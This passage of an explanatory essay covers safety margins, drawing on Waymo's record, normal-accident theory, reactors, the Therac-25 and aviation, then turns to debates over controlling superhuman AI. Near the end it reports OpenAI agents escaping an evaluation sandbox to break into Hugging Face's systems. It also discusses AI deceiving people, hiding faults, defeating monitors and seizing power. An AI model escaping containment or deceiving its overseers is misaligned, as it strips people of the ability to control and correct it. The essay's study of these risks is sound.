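Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and a good record can arise by luck. The "rule of three" puts a limit on what such a record proves. If each trial has a probability $p$ of disaster, the chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without one is $(1-p)^n$. The highest value of $p$ that 95% confidence allows is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

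If $n$ trials produce no disasters, the disaster rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A warning system that has run for 40 years without a catastrophic error could still have a 7.5% chance of one each year.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). To show that a driverless fleet kills no more people per mile than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles, it would need to drive

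$$\frac{3}{1.09 / 100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. In 2016 that looked like a reason to doubt that test driving could ever settle the matter. Waymo was less than four million miles short of it at the end of June 2026. At the two million miles a week that Infobae reports, its cars passed the mark in July.

But those miles included at least one death. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025, in which an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it. According to Waymo, a human-driven SUV hit them from behind at high speed, and the pile-up killed one person. Nobody would blame the Waymo, but Waymo's crash statistics count collisions regardless of fault, as does the human death rate of 1.09. Excluding this death would mean also excluding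 blameless drivers from the human rate, which would lower that rate and raise the number of miles required. If the death counts and is the only one, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the target rises to roughly 435 million miles.

The 275 million miles figure is also too low for other reasons. It relies on the national death rate, which covers freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets, and Waymo advises against using national averages. Reaching the target would also show only that the machine is no worse than people. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. The serious-injury figures are much stronger evidence, because three crashes could happen by chance if the true average were seven or eight, but would be very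 unlikely if it were 58.

Another difficulty is that the rule of three assumes every mile is an independent trial of the same system. Waymo changes its software regularly and pools the miles from all versions, because separating them would leave too few miles per version for statistical analysis. A week-old release has almost no miles of its own. And if every car shares a flaw that matters only in rare conditions, millions of miles in ordinary conditions will not reveal it.

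No new human driver comes close to this standard either. Waymo estimates that a person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, so driving 275 million miles without a death would take more than 300 lifetimes. People get a licence after a short test because a century of experience has shown roughly how bad the worst drivers are, and because one driver's failings are confined to one car.

### One flaw in every car

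In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. American drivers must not pass a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars would stop for the bus, but the update unintentionally caused some of them to drive on because the software classified them as being in the bus's way.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains the company's own account, gives the dates:

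| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20 | First release of the software |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| September 22 | First known incident |
| October | Engineers find the cause while studying a rise in such incidents |
| October 30 | A safety committee orders an urgent fix |
| November 5 to 17 | The fix reaches all 3,067 cars |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall |

Waymo finished updating its cars 56 days after the first known incident. It spent 38 days finding the cause and deciding what to do, and 18 getting the fix to the fleet. A recall of ordinary cars depends on thousands of owners bringing them in, but Waymo owned every car and finished the repair before filing the recall paperwork.

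However, a correction that takes 56 days can't protect a child crossing the road, who could be hit within seconds. If one of these cars had driven at a child, the child would have had to rely on the car's separate ability to detect and avoid pedestrians, which the flaw didn't affect. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour.

The fix was only partly successful. The Austin school district counted 19 incidents, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them came after a reassuring letter from Waymo on November 5. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but later incidents did not. Talk1370, a local radio station, reported that another Waymo passed a bus in Austin on March 25, 2026, while children were boarding. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry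 into whether the fix worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The company could update 3,000 cars in under two weeks, but it seems to have needed about half a year to find a fix that worked.

One of the later incidents complicates the comparison with people. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes how an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on January 12. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The software had stopped correctly,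 but the human safeguard overruled it. Five vehicles with ordinary drivers also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was still stopped, and no software update can teach those drivers to stop.

Waymo has reported other flaws besides the school-bus one. In May 2026 it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) with NHTSA because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. In July it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) because the cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Each of these flaws was in Waymo's software for driverless operation, so it affected the whole fleet.

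### Stalled cars in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The outage began at around 1:09 p.m., according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025), and disabled traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally request human confirmation that it is safe to go. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains that so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late. Cars stopped in the road, and traffic backed up behind them.

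When a single car can't resolve a situation, stopping and requesting help is about the safest thing it can do. The arrangement failed because many cars requested help at once. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a team can answer 40 requests a minute and usually gets 20. If a power cut raises the number to 80, the queue grows by 40 every minute, and after half an hour 1,200 cars are waiting. Any team with a fixed number of people has a limit on how many requests it can answer. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

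Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it was suspending the service, nearly six hours after the power went out (Mission Local, 2025). The cars were back on Sunday afternoon. Most of the harm was lost time, which leaves a wide margin for error. But one reason Waymo gave for stopping was to keep access clear for emergency crews, and a delayed ambulance can lead to a death that a table of crashes per mile would not include. Koopman similarly thinks that safety dashboards in general can understate the importance of rare cases and traffic jams.

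Waymo promised an update within three days. Future Transport-News reports that Waymo had added the confirmation requests as a precaution at an earlier stage of the service, and that they had worked well enough in smaller incidents. The update gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can decide more for themselves. That should shorten the queue in the next power cut, but fewer people will be able to tell a car to wait if the software misjudges a junction where the traffic lights are out.

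## The case that system design matters more than who decides

When Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco, the way Waymo had connected them to its staff contributed more than any single decision, because every car that needed help from staff joined the same queue. Many safety researchers think serious accidents usually happen this way. They think the margin for error depends mainly on how an organisation links its parts, how much slack it leaves between them, and who may stop the process, and much less on whether a person or a machine makes each decision.

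### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of this kind after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He published it in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, and his later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, summarizes it. Every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and staff, so engineers add backups, buffers and alarms. These usually deal with one failure at a time. The danger comes when two or more small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw.

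Such combinations are more likely in systems that Perrow calls interactively complex. Their parts sit close together, share components and feed back into one another, and operators often have only indirect readings of what is happening inside. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in the first can upset the second. On an assembly line, by contrast, a breakdown in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Designers cannot check every combination in advance, because a plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts that could fail together and about 166 million groups of three.

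Complexity makes a failure hard to understand, and tight coupling makes it hard to stop. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow a fixed order and can't be delayed, and there are few substitutes for a missing part. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so a break is easy to understand but can't be contained. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its decisions have unexpected side effects, but a dean can delay or retract a bad one. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, errors take a long time to correct and can cause harm quickly. Perrow concludes that such a system will eventually have an accident that its safeguards cannot prevent. He calls these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

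At Three Mile Island, four things went wrong together. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one alone. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators cut back the emergency water supply, as their training required, and more than half the core melted. Perrow thinks the whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours in hadn't seen what was wrong.

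Williams and Yampolskiy cite a reply to Perrow by Shrivastava and colleagues, who say that an accident's inevitability has no practical importance if the accident is likely to come long after the system has closed. This argument is more reassuring for a single plant than for an industry. A plant with a one in 10,000 chance of such an accident each year will probably never have one, but 400 such plants will have one every 25 years on average.

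Perrow's theory also covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. He classes the Challenger shuttle, the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India as avoidable, because designers, managers and workers made large mistakes. Failures of single components are far more common than system accidents, and many end harmlessly by luck. After Bhopal, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly but lacked other conditions for a catastrophe, such as the wrong wind direction or an unwarned population nearby.

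### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids to learn why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises the habits they found. These organisations keep looking for kinds of failure they haven't yet met, and they treat a long period without problems as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough. They hire people with varied training so that someone will question the obvious explanation of an odd reading. A small group always watches the state of the whole operation. Teams practise improvising, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt work.

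These habits relate to a dilemma that Perrow thought might have no solution. Tight coupling calls for central control, because responses must be immediate and only the people at the top see the whole system. Complexity calls for local control, because only the operators nearest a strange failure can make sense of it. High-reliability organisations try to have both by centralising goals and training while leaving many decisions to the people on the spot. On an aircraft carrier, for example, the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that this sailor can only abort a landing, not approve one. After a mistaken abort, the pilot can usually try again, so the error is far less serious than a mistaken landing.

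The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (Princeton University Press, 1993), using formerly classified archives. Few organisations have had better reasons to be careful, so this was a favourable test for high-reliability theory, but he found a history of close calls. *Limits of safety*, a conference summary of the research, reports his explanation that extra safety devices often created hidden shared failures, tight coupling spread one failure to other systems, and people's narrow interests limited what the organisations learned.

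One of Sagan's cases shows how a backup can add to the danger. The United States had a radar station at Thule in Greenland to warn of Soviet missiles, and the Air Force kept a bomber circling nearby to report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, it could have silenced both the radar and the bomber, and their silence would have looked like confirmation of a Soviet attack.

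A defender of high-reliability theory can say that the safeguards worked, because no accidental nuclear war followed, so the close calls alone don't settle whether the theory is right. The military's response to them is better evidence against it. A high-reliability organisation studies its near misses, and Sagan found that the military often learned nothing from them or learned the wrong lesson.

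Dulac and colleagues think the high-reliability researchers and Perrow are both partly mistaken. The organisations that impressed the high-reliability researchers were not very complex or tightly coupled. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing, send an aircraft elsewhere or cancel flying in bad weather with few consequences. The good record of these organisations therefore supports Perrow's theory. But Perrow is pessimistic because he treats redundancy as the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling, and they can limit the damage from an accident without predicting its cause, as shipbuilders do when they add lifeboats.

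Good habits can also decay through the practical drift described earlier. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, as reported by Williams and Yampolskiy, this drift loosens the coupling and does no visible harm for years, until an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again and they are out of practice. A good safety record can hide this decline, and may even encourage it by making people complacent.

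### What these theories recommend for AI

Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, argues that in high-risk uses the people and the AI system together have to form a high-reliability organisation. He thinks nobody should deploy an AI system if the people around it could never achieve that. His example is face recognition, which police in South Wales used at 15 public events to catch 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants. It also raised 2,451 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms were wrong. Officers at an event can still use such a system safely if they check every alarm before acting, but an officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, has no time to check. The same software, with the same error rate, could therefore leave a wide margin for error in the first setting and almost none in the second.

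He also wants AI systems to watch for near misses in their own behaviour and to combine several different models, so that one model's flaw does less damage. The benefit of combining models depends on their failing differently. At the error correlation of 0.77 between AI forecasting models mentioned earlier, five models are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones.

A more ambitious proposal is to have AI monitor the human team for overconfidence, complacency and loss of attention, with the power to halt operations. This would be useful where halting is safe, as it is for a carrier landing. During surgery, a mistaken halt could injure the patient, and the monitor would be another safety device of the kind Perrow and Sagan found to interact badly with the rest of the system.

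In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and regulators restrict dangerous uses. They argue that a system has to perform well at less important work before anyone gives it consequential work, and that this filters out the systems that go badly wrong.

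Their approach to control avoids both trusting a well-trained model and having a person approve everything it does. Approval of every action, they think, either turns the person into a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security:

- A system that malfunctions falls back to a safe state.
- Operations stop automatically when a measurement passes a preset limit.
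- Each system has access only to the data and tools its task requires.
- Designers make its actions reversible wherever they can.

They apply the same thinking to society and call it resilience, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it wherever it starts. They oppose policies that would confine powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a flaw in a model that everyone uses would affect every product built on it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they add that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such physical bottleneck. A policy that relied on keeping models secret would fail once somebody found a cheaper way to train them.

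A reply, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Its author thinks some of the policy conclusions may be right anyway, and many of the resilience measures would help under either view. The slow pace matters more, because it gives organisations time to notice accidents and redesign their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also excludes military AI, where the case for a shrinking margin for error is strongest.

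### Three reactors

The margin for error in a nuclear reactor depends partly on physics. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, $k$, is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. The reaction dies away if $k$ is below 1 and grows exponentially if $k$ is above 1.

How fast it grows depends on the time from one generation of fissions to the next. Most neutrons emerge at once, and in a reactor built with graphite they cause the next fission within roughly a thousandth of a second. But about 0.65% of them are "delayed neutrons", which emerge when fragments of the split nuclei decay, on average about 13 seconds later. The average time between generations is then

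$$\bar{t} \approx 0.9935 \times 0.001 + 0.0065 \times 13 \approx 0.085 \text{ seconds}$$

This is 85 times as long as it would be without the delayed neutrons. For $k$ slightly above 1, the time the reaction takes to double is roughly

$$t_{\text{double}} \approx \frac{\bar{t} \ln 2}{k-1}$$

At $k = 1.0006$, the reaction takes 98 seconds to double, long enough for a person to respond. If every neutron were prompt, it would take about one second. The reaction stays slow only while it depends on delayed neutrons to keep going, until $k$ passes about 1.0065. Beyond that point, the prompt neutrons sustain it by themselves. At $k = 1.0165$, one percentage point higher, it doubles about 14 times per second.

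Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, on December 2, 1942, under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. It had no containment building. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building superhuman AI, describes how Fermi announced in advance which movement of the control rod would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off. He raised the neutron multiplication factor, $k$, to 1.0006, let the reaction double every two minutes for 28 minutes, and then shut it down.

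According to the website, Fermi's understanding kept Chicago safe, although the pile had few visible precautions. This is largely right, but he also stayed well below the threshold and ran the pile at low power, which left room for some error in his theory. According to the same account, an unknown effect could still have contaminated the city. Such an effect made the yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test three times what physicists expected, because a form of lithium they thought was inert reacted.

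A strong enough containment building can protect people from an accident that nobody understands yet. At Three Mile Island, the 0.65% gap hardly mattered, because the chain reaction had stopped within seconds of the first fault and the core melted from the heat of decaying fission fragments. Nobody could predict what the reactor would do, as Fermi could with his. According to Perrow, the designers had not imagined that steam pockets could mislead the operators, or that the hot zirconium in the core could react with water. The containment building held, though Perrow says it came close to a breach.

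Chernobyl had neither protection when it exploded on April 26, 1986. In that reactor design, steam in the cooling channels could strengthen the reaction, which produced more steam. For a test at low power, the operators had disabled safety systems and withdrawn most of the control rods. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite tips of the rods briefly strengthened the reaction as they entered the core. The power surged within seconds, and the reactor lacked the kind of containment that had held in Pennsylvania. An international advisory group largely blamed the operators in 1986, but gave much more weight to the design in 1992. This fits Perrow's claim that investigators usually blame operators first, which avoids an expensive redesign.

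Narayanan and Kapoor compare civilian AI to nuclear power. They say nuclear accidents do their damage locally, which gives each country a reason to be careful. Chernobyl is a poor example of this, because two days after the accident its fallout set off radiation alarms at a Swedish power plant more than 1,000 kilometres away.

### The Therac-25

Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. It could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, so the target had to be in place before the beam came on. In two of the accidents, an operator chose the wrong mode and corrected it within a few seconds, too quickly for the software to register the change properly, and the strong beam reached the patient directly.

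Earlier machines in the Therac-25's line also had software. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, explain that on those machines the computer only added convenience to hardware that could work without it, and the manufacturer kept the standard safety interlocks. On the Therac-25, software took over many of those checks. The older Therac-20 had a related editing fault. BTW Media reports that this fault could blow fuses or trip breakers, but that independent circuits kept the beam off. The comparison is unusually clean because both machines had similar software with a similar fault, but the Therac-20's independent circuits limited the result to a nuisance for technicians.

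The machine's faults also took a long time to correct. After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, the manufacturer suspected a faulty switch, changed the design and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, but more overdoses followed. American and Canadian regulators advised hospitals to stop routine treatments in February 1987, about 20 months after the first accident. Thirty years later, *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) found that engineers still often replaced hardware backups and interlocks with software in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants.

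### Airliners

Commercial aviation widened its margin for error over several decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety* (2024) that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, about a 39-fold improvement. Better engines, radar and flight simulators account for some of this, so it can't all be attributed to safety institutions.

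The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows why grounding aircraft has to be combined with finding the cause of a crash. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets and engineers modified them, but flights resumed in March before anyone had found the cause. About two weeks later another Comet broke up, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate. Investigators then put a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights, until the metal split from fatigue. Other manufacturers could use that finding, so it also improved aircraft models that had never crashed.

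Perrow notes that air traffic control also became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes became feasible. Dulac and colleagues describe how the system now divides the sky into sectors, limits how aircraft pass between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller's mistake can be corrected before it endangers anyone. Pilots in the United States have also been able to report near misses confidentially since 1976, so investigators can study hazards without waiting for a crash.

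Lawfare recommends aviation as a model for AI because its rules come in layers. Regulators approve an aircraft before it flies, and they also decide who may fly it, how airlines maintain it and where it may land. Aviation's standard for catastrophic failures would be difficult to copy. Regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, proving this with test flights would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the known strength and failure rates of parts, and they rule out designs in which a single failure would be fatal. Even with these safeguards, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after its second crash.

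### Which of these protections AI has

| | Theory that predicts its behaviour | Containment | Accidents stay local | Authority that can halt use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile-1 | Yes | None | Never tested | Yes, the team itself |
| Three Mile Island | Partial | Strong building | Mostly | Yes |
| Chernobyl | Partial, and operators lacked it | Weak | No | Yes, but too late |
| Therac-25 | None for the software | Mostly software | One patient at a time, in several hospitals | Yes, after 20 months |
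| Airliners | Good for structure and engines | Distance between aircraft | Usually | Yes |
| Driverless taxis | None for the driving software | Brakes and a limited service area | Crashes do, software flaws don't | Yes |
| General-purpose AI agents | None | Mostly software | Not reliably | Partial |

Many of the safeguards developed for earlier machines also apply to driverless taxis. They need permits, federal investigators study their accidents, and a regulator can take them off the road. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo in large part because it lost its licence, and they think it lost the market because of its poor safety record. If they are right, careful design can give a company a commercial advantage.

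General-purpose agents have much less protection. Developers can forecast a model's average prediction error quite well from the computing power used to train it, but they have no comparable way to forecast which dangerous abilities will appear. The journalist Derek Thompson considers this the reason AI is abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor replied to him in 2026 that resilience doesn't require anyone to predict the danger. The containment at Three Mile Island supports them, but it was a concrete building, whereas an agent's containment is mostly software, as the Therac-25's was.

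In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating in a supposedly isolated environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face noticed it first and disclosed it on July 16, four days before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source.

People in aviation learned from accidents because investigators heard about them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that Europe's reporting duty has important limits, and that some incidents will go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty in light of its purpose. It illustrates this risk with two incidents from May and June 2026, involving RubyGems and an Australian government health portal.

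The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, which is the closest equivalent to grounding an aircraft. This works best when the company runs the model on its own computers. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy, and Narayanan and Kapoor say such models are only months behind the most capable ones.

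### Whether AI tightens the coupling

A weak point in this position is that handing decisions to a machine can change the design of the system around them, so people can't always choose the design separately from who decides.

Designers have always been tempted to couple systems tightly because doing so is more efficient. Perrow cites Canadian reactors that are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise write that letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end will be an "ever-present temptation". They expect the added risk to act as a natural check, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using.

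That check works well for frequent errors and badly for rare disasters. Suppose a company holds every large payment for an hour. The hold costs 1 million dollars a year and prevents an accident that would have a 1% chance each year of doing 500 million dollars of damage. On average, the hold prevents 5 million dollars of damage a year. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying 50 million, the hold saves the company only half a million a year, so it gains by dropping the hold. It would then have a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident, while more cautious competitors lost business. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have often pushed the cost of poor safety onto others, and they rely on regulation to make the companies pay. But regulators would have to act before the accident, because a bankrupt company cannot pay for the damage.

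In the deployments described earlier, Swedish hospitals saved reading work largely by dropping the second radiologist for most women, and Waymo relieved its overloaded staff by letting its cars make more decisions themselves. Neither change was reckless, but both reduced workload by removing a person who could have caught a mistake.

Perrow's list comparing loose and tight coupling suggests why AI might add to this pressure. Loosely coupled systems often have buffers by luck, whereas somebody has to design them into tightly coupled ones. Much of the slack in human institutions is there by luck. For example, a payment waits overnight because the clerk has gone home, and in the morning a colleague asks about it. Nobody planned or listed that delay as a safeguard, so a company that automates the clerk's job may remove it without noticing. Designers can put the delay back, as stock exchanges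 did with trading halts, but only if they know it was there and somebody pays for it.

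## The case that superhuman AI would allow no second try

A company that removes a useful delay can restore it after an accident if the accident leaves someone able to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, think an accident with superhuman AI would leave no one alive to correct the mistake. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that today's methods would give such an AI goals its makers never intended, that it could pursue those goals best without people in the way, and that it would be capable of killing everyone.

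Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend for it, can be solved. They see it as similar to other hard problems that people have solved by trial and error. Steven Adler notes in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they even want humanity to build superhuman AI eventually. Yudkowsky wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. He thinks nearly all the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time a failure would kill everyone.

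The book's tenth chapter divides the development of AI into two periods, before and after an AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone or to stop its makers from changing its goals. Engineers can only test their methods in the first period, because a failed test in the second would kill the testers, but the methods have to work in the second. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the book's website, describes the AI that people can safely test as operating under "a different regime" from the one that matters.

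*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the chapter's comparisons with other kinds of engineering. Nuclear reactors can go wrong faster than people can respond. Computer security has to withstand an opponent who searches for rare cases the designers overlooked, and with superhuman AI that opponent could be the system itself. Defects in space probes often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach the probe.

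### Two lost spacecraft

In 2026, Yudkowsky developed the comparison with space probes and suggested "irretrievability" as a clearer name for the problem. One of his examples is Viking 1, a NASA lander that had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to weaken. Its designers had foreseen that it might need repairs and built it to accept new software by radio. On November 11, 1982, engineers sent an update to stop the battery from discharging below a minimum voltage. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact.

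The mistake on Viking 1 destroyed the means of correcting it, so no amount of time would have been enough. Knowing exactly what had gone wrong would not have helped, nor would more warning.

The fault was an ordinary software error, and a trial on a copy of the lander's computer might have exposed it. Viking 1 is therefore better evidence that repair mechanisms are fragile than that their failures are unforeseeable. Yudkowsky concludes that the radio link reduced the problem of the lander's remoteness but did not eliminate it. Adler applies the same reasoning to a plan to detect a misaligned AI early and switch it off, since that plan would itself have to work the first time. He is torn, because he feels that some such arrangement should be able to make the system more robust.

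NASA lost the Mars Observer spacecraft despite its experience. It had flown earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics very well. It launched the spacecraft in September 1992 and lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions.

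The mission cost 813 million dollars, but NASA survived to investigate the failure and fly other probes. Adler notes that a space agency can pay for another try, but according to the book, humanity could not try again after a failure with superhuman AI.

Spacecraft also show that engineers can succeed the first time. Viking 1 landed safely and ran for six years before the bad update. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept this but attribute such successes to a solid understanding and strong predictive theories, which they say AI researchers lack. Kraus finds historical analogies informative but warns that they can mislead, since choosing a different analogy can make the problem look easier. For example, nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while the predecessors of superhuman AI have so far been mostly fairly harmless chat assistants. That description was easier to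 defend in 2025, before AI agents broke into real companies' systems in 2026.

### What people can learn beforehand

Many critics accept that there may be a critical try. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But he expects researchers to learn a lot before then from experiments and failures. They can already build and study small models of alignment failures. He also expects developers to keep training their systems as capabilities grow, so safety methods would never have to carry over from weak AI to strong AI in a single step.

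Christiano also doesn't expect an AI to hide its abilities until it is ready to strike. Training rewards impressive work, so it would tend to eliminate systems that held back. By the time an AI could build devastating new technology, earlier systems would have openly done something slightly less impressive.

Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, similarly argued in 2022 that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give researchers several chances to catch the deception and improve their methods.

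The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes having only one try from being likely to fail in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the drinker could not learn from a fatal poisoning, but it is very safe. People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. The claim that nobody could do this with AI needs a separate argument.

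Safer systems might also help people align the next ones. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* outlines a plan that emphasises automated alignment research. Christiano argues that AI able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment work, so safety need not fall behind as progress accelerates.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system capable enough to produce useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone. Christiano thinks checking an idea is much easier than inventing it in almost every field. But much of that ease comes from being able to try the idea out. Nobody can safely try out an alignment proposal on a superhuman AI, so people would have to rely more on theory and on tests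 of weaker systems.

### Whether they would learn enough

Yudkowsky doubts that people will learn enough from weaker AI systems. Christiano had accused him of sliding between that claim and the claim that people can learn nothing from them. In 2026 Yudkowsky complained that critics keep answering a claim he doesn't make. He says he has never argued that people can learn nothing from weaker systems, or that theory alone could make AI safe. MIRI had already published his statement that people could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems.

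How much is enough depends on how the safeguards fit together. Suppose that safety requires $n$ lessons from weaker systems to hold for a stronger one, and that each has an independent chance $t$ of doing so. The chance that all of them hold is

$$P_{\text{all}} = t^n$$

If ten lessons each had an independent two-thirds chance of holding, the chance that all ten would hold is only 1.7%. Even at 95% each, it is only about 60%, so researchers could learn a great deal and still fail.

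Now suppose instead that there are $n$ separate ways to prevent disaster and any one of them is enough. Then the chance of success is

$$P_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-t)^n$$

If any one of three safeguards is enough for success, and each independently has a two-thirds chance of working, the chance of success is about 96%. Yudkowsky's pessimism resembles a different calculation, in which everything has to work. Christiano leans towards the first when he says that hopes for alignment can be "disjunctive", meaning that there are several routes to success. His optimism depends on those routes failing independently. If one ability, such as deceiving every kind of monitor, would defeat all three safeguards, the chance of success falls back to two-thirds.

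One reason Yudkowsky expects many lessons not to carry over is that an AI could learn to look better behaved than it is. He considers where this problem would fall if all the problems of aligning superhuman AI were listed in the order they would first appear as systems improve. With no other information, he guesses the middle, so about half of the others would appear only after systems had begun to hide their faults. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance, and that if they solve it, they can see the later problems and work on those too.

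Kraus argues that the book never explains why there should be a clean break between AI weak enough to study and AI strong enough to be fatal. If abilities grow gradually, methods that work on one generation may need only small changes for the next. Yudkowsky answers that Mars Observer also travelled to Mars gradually. He also cites France in 1940, whose generals expected German troops to take at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would have left time to move French troops into position. The Germans advanced gradually, but too fast for France to correct its plan.

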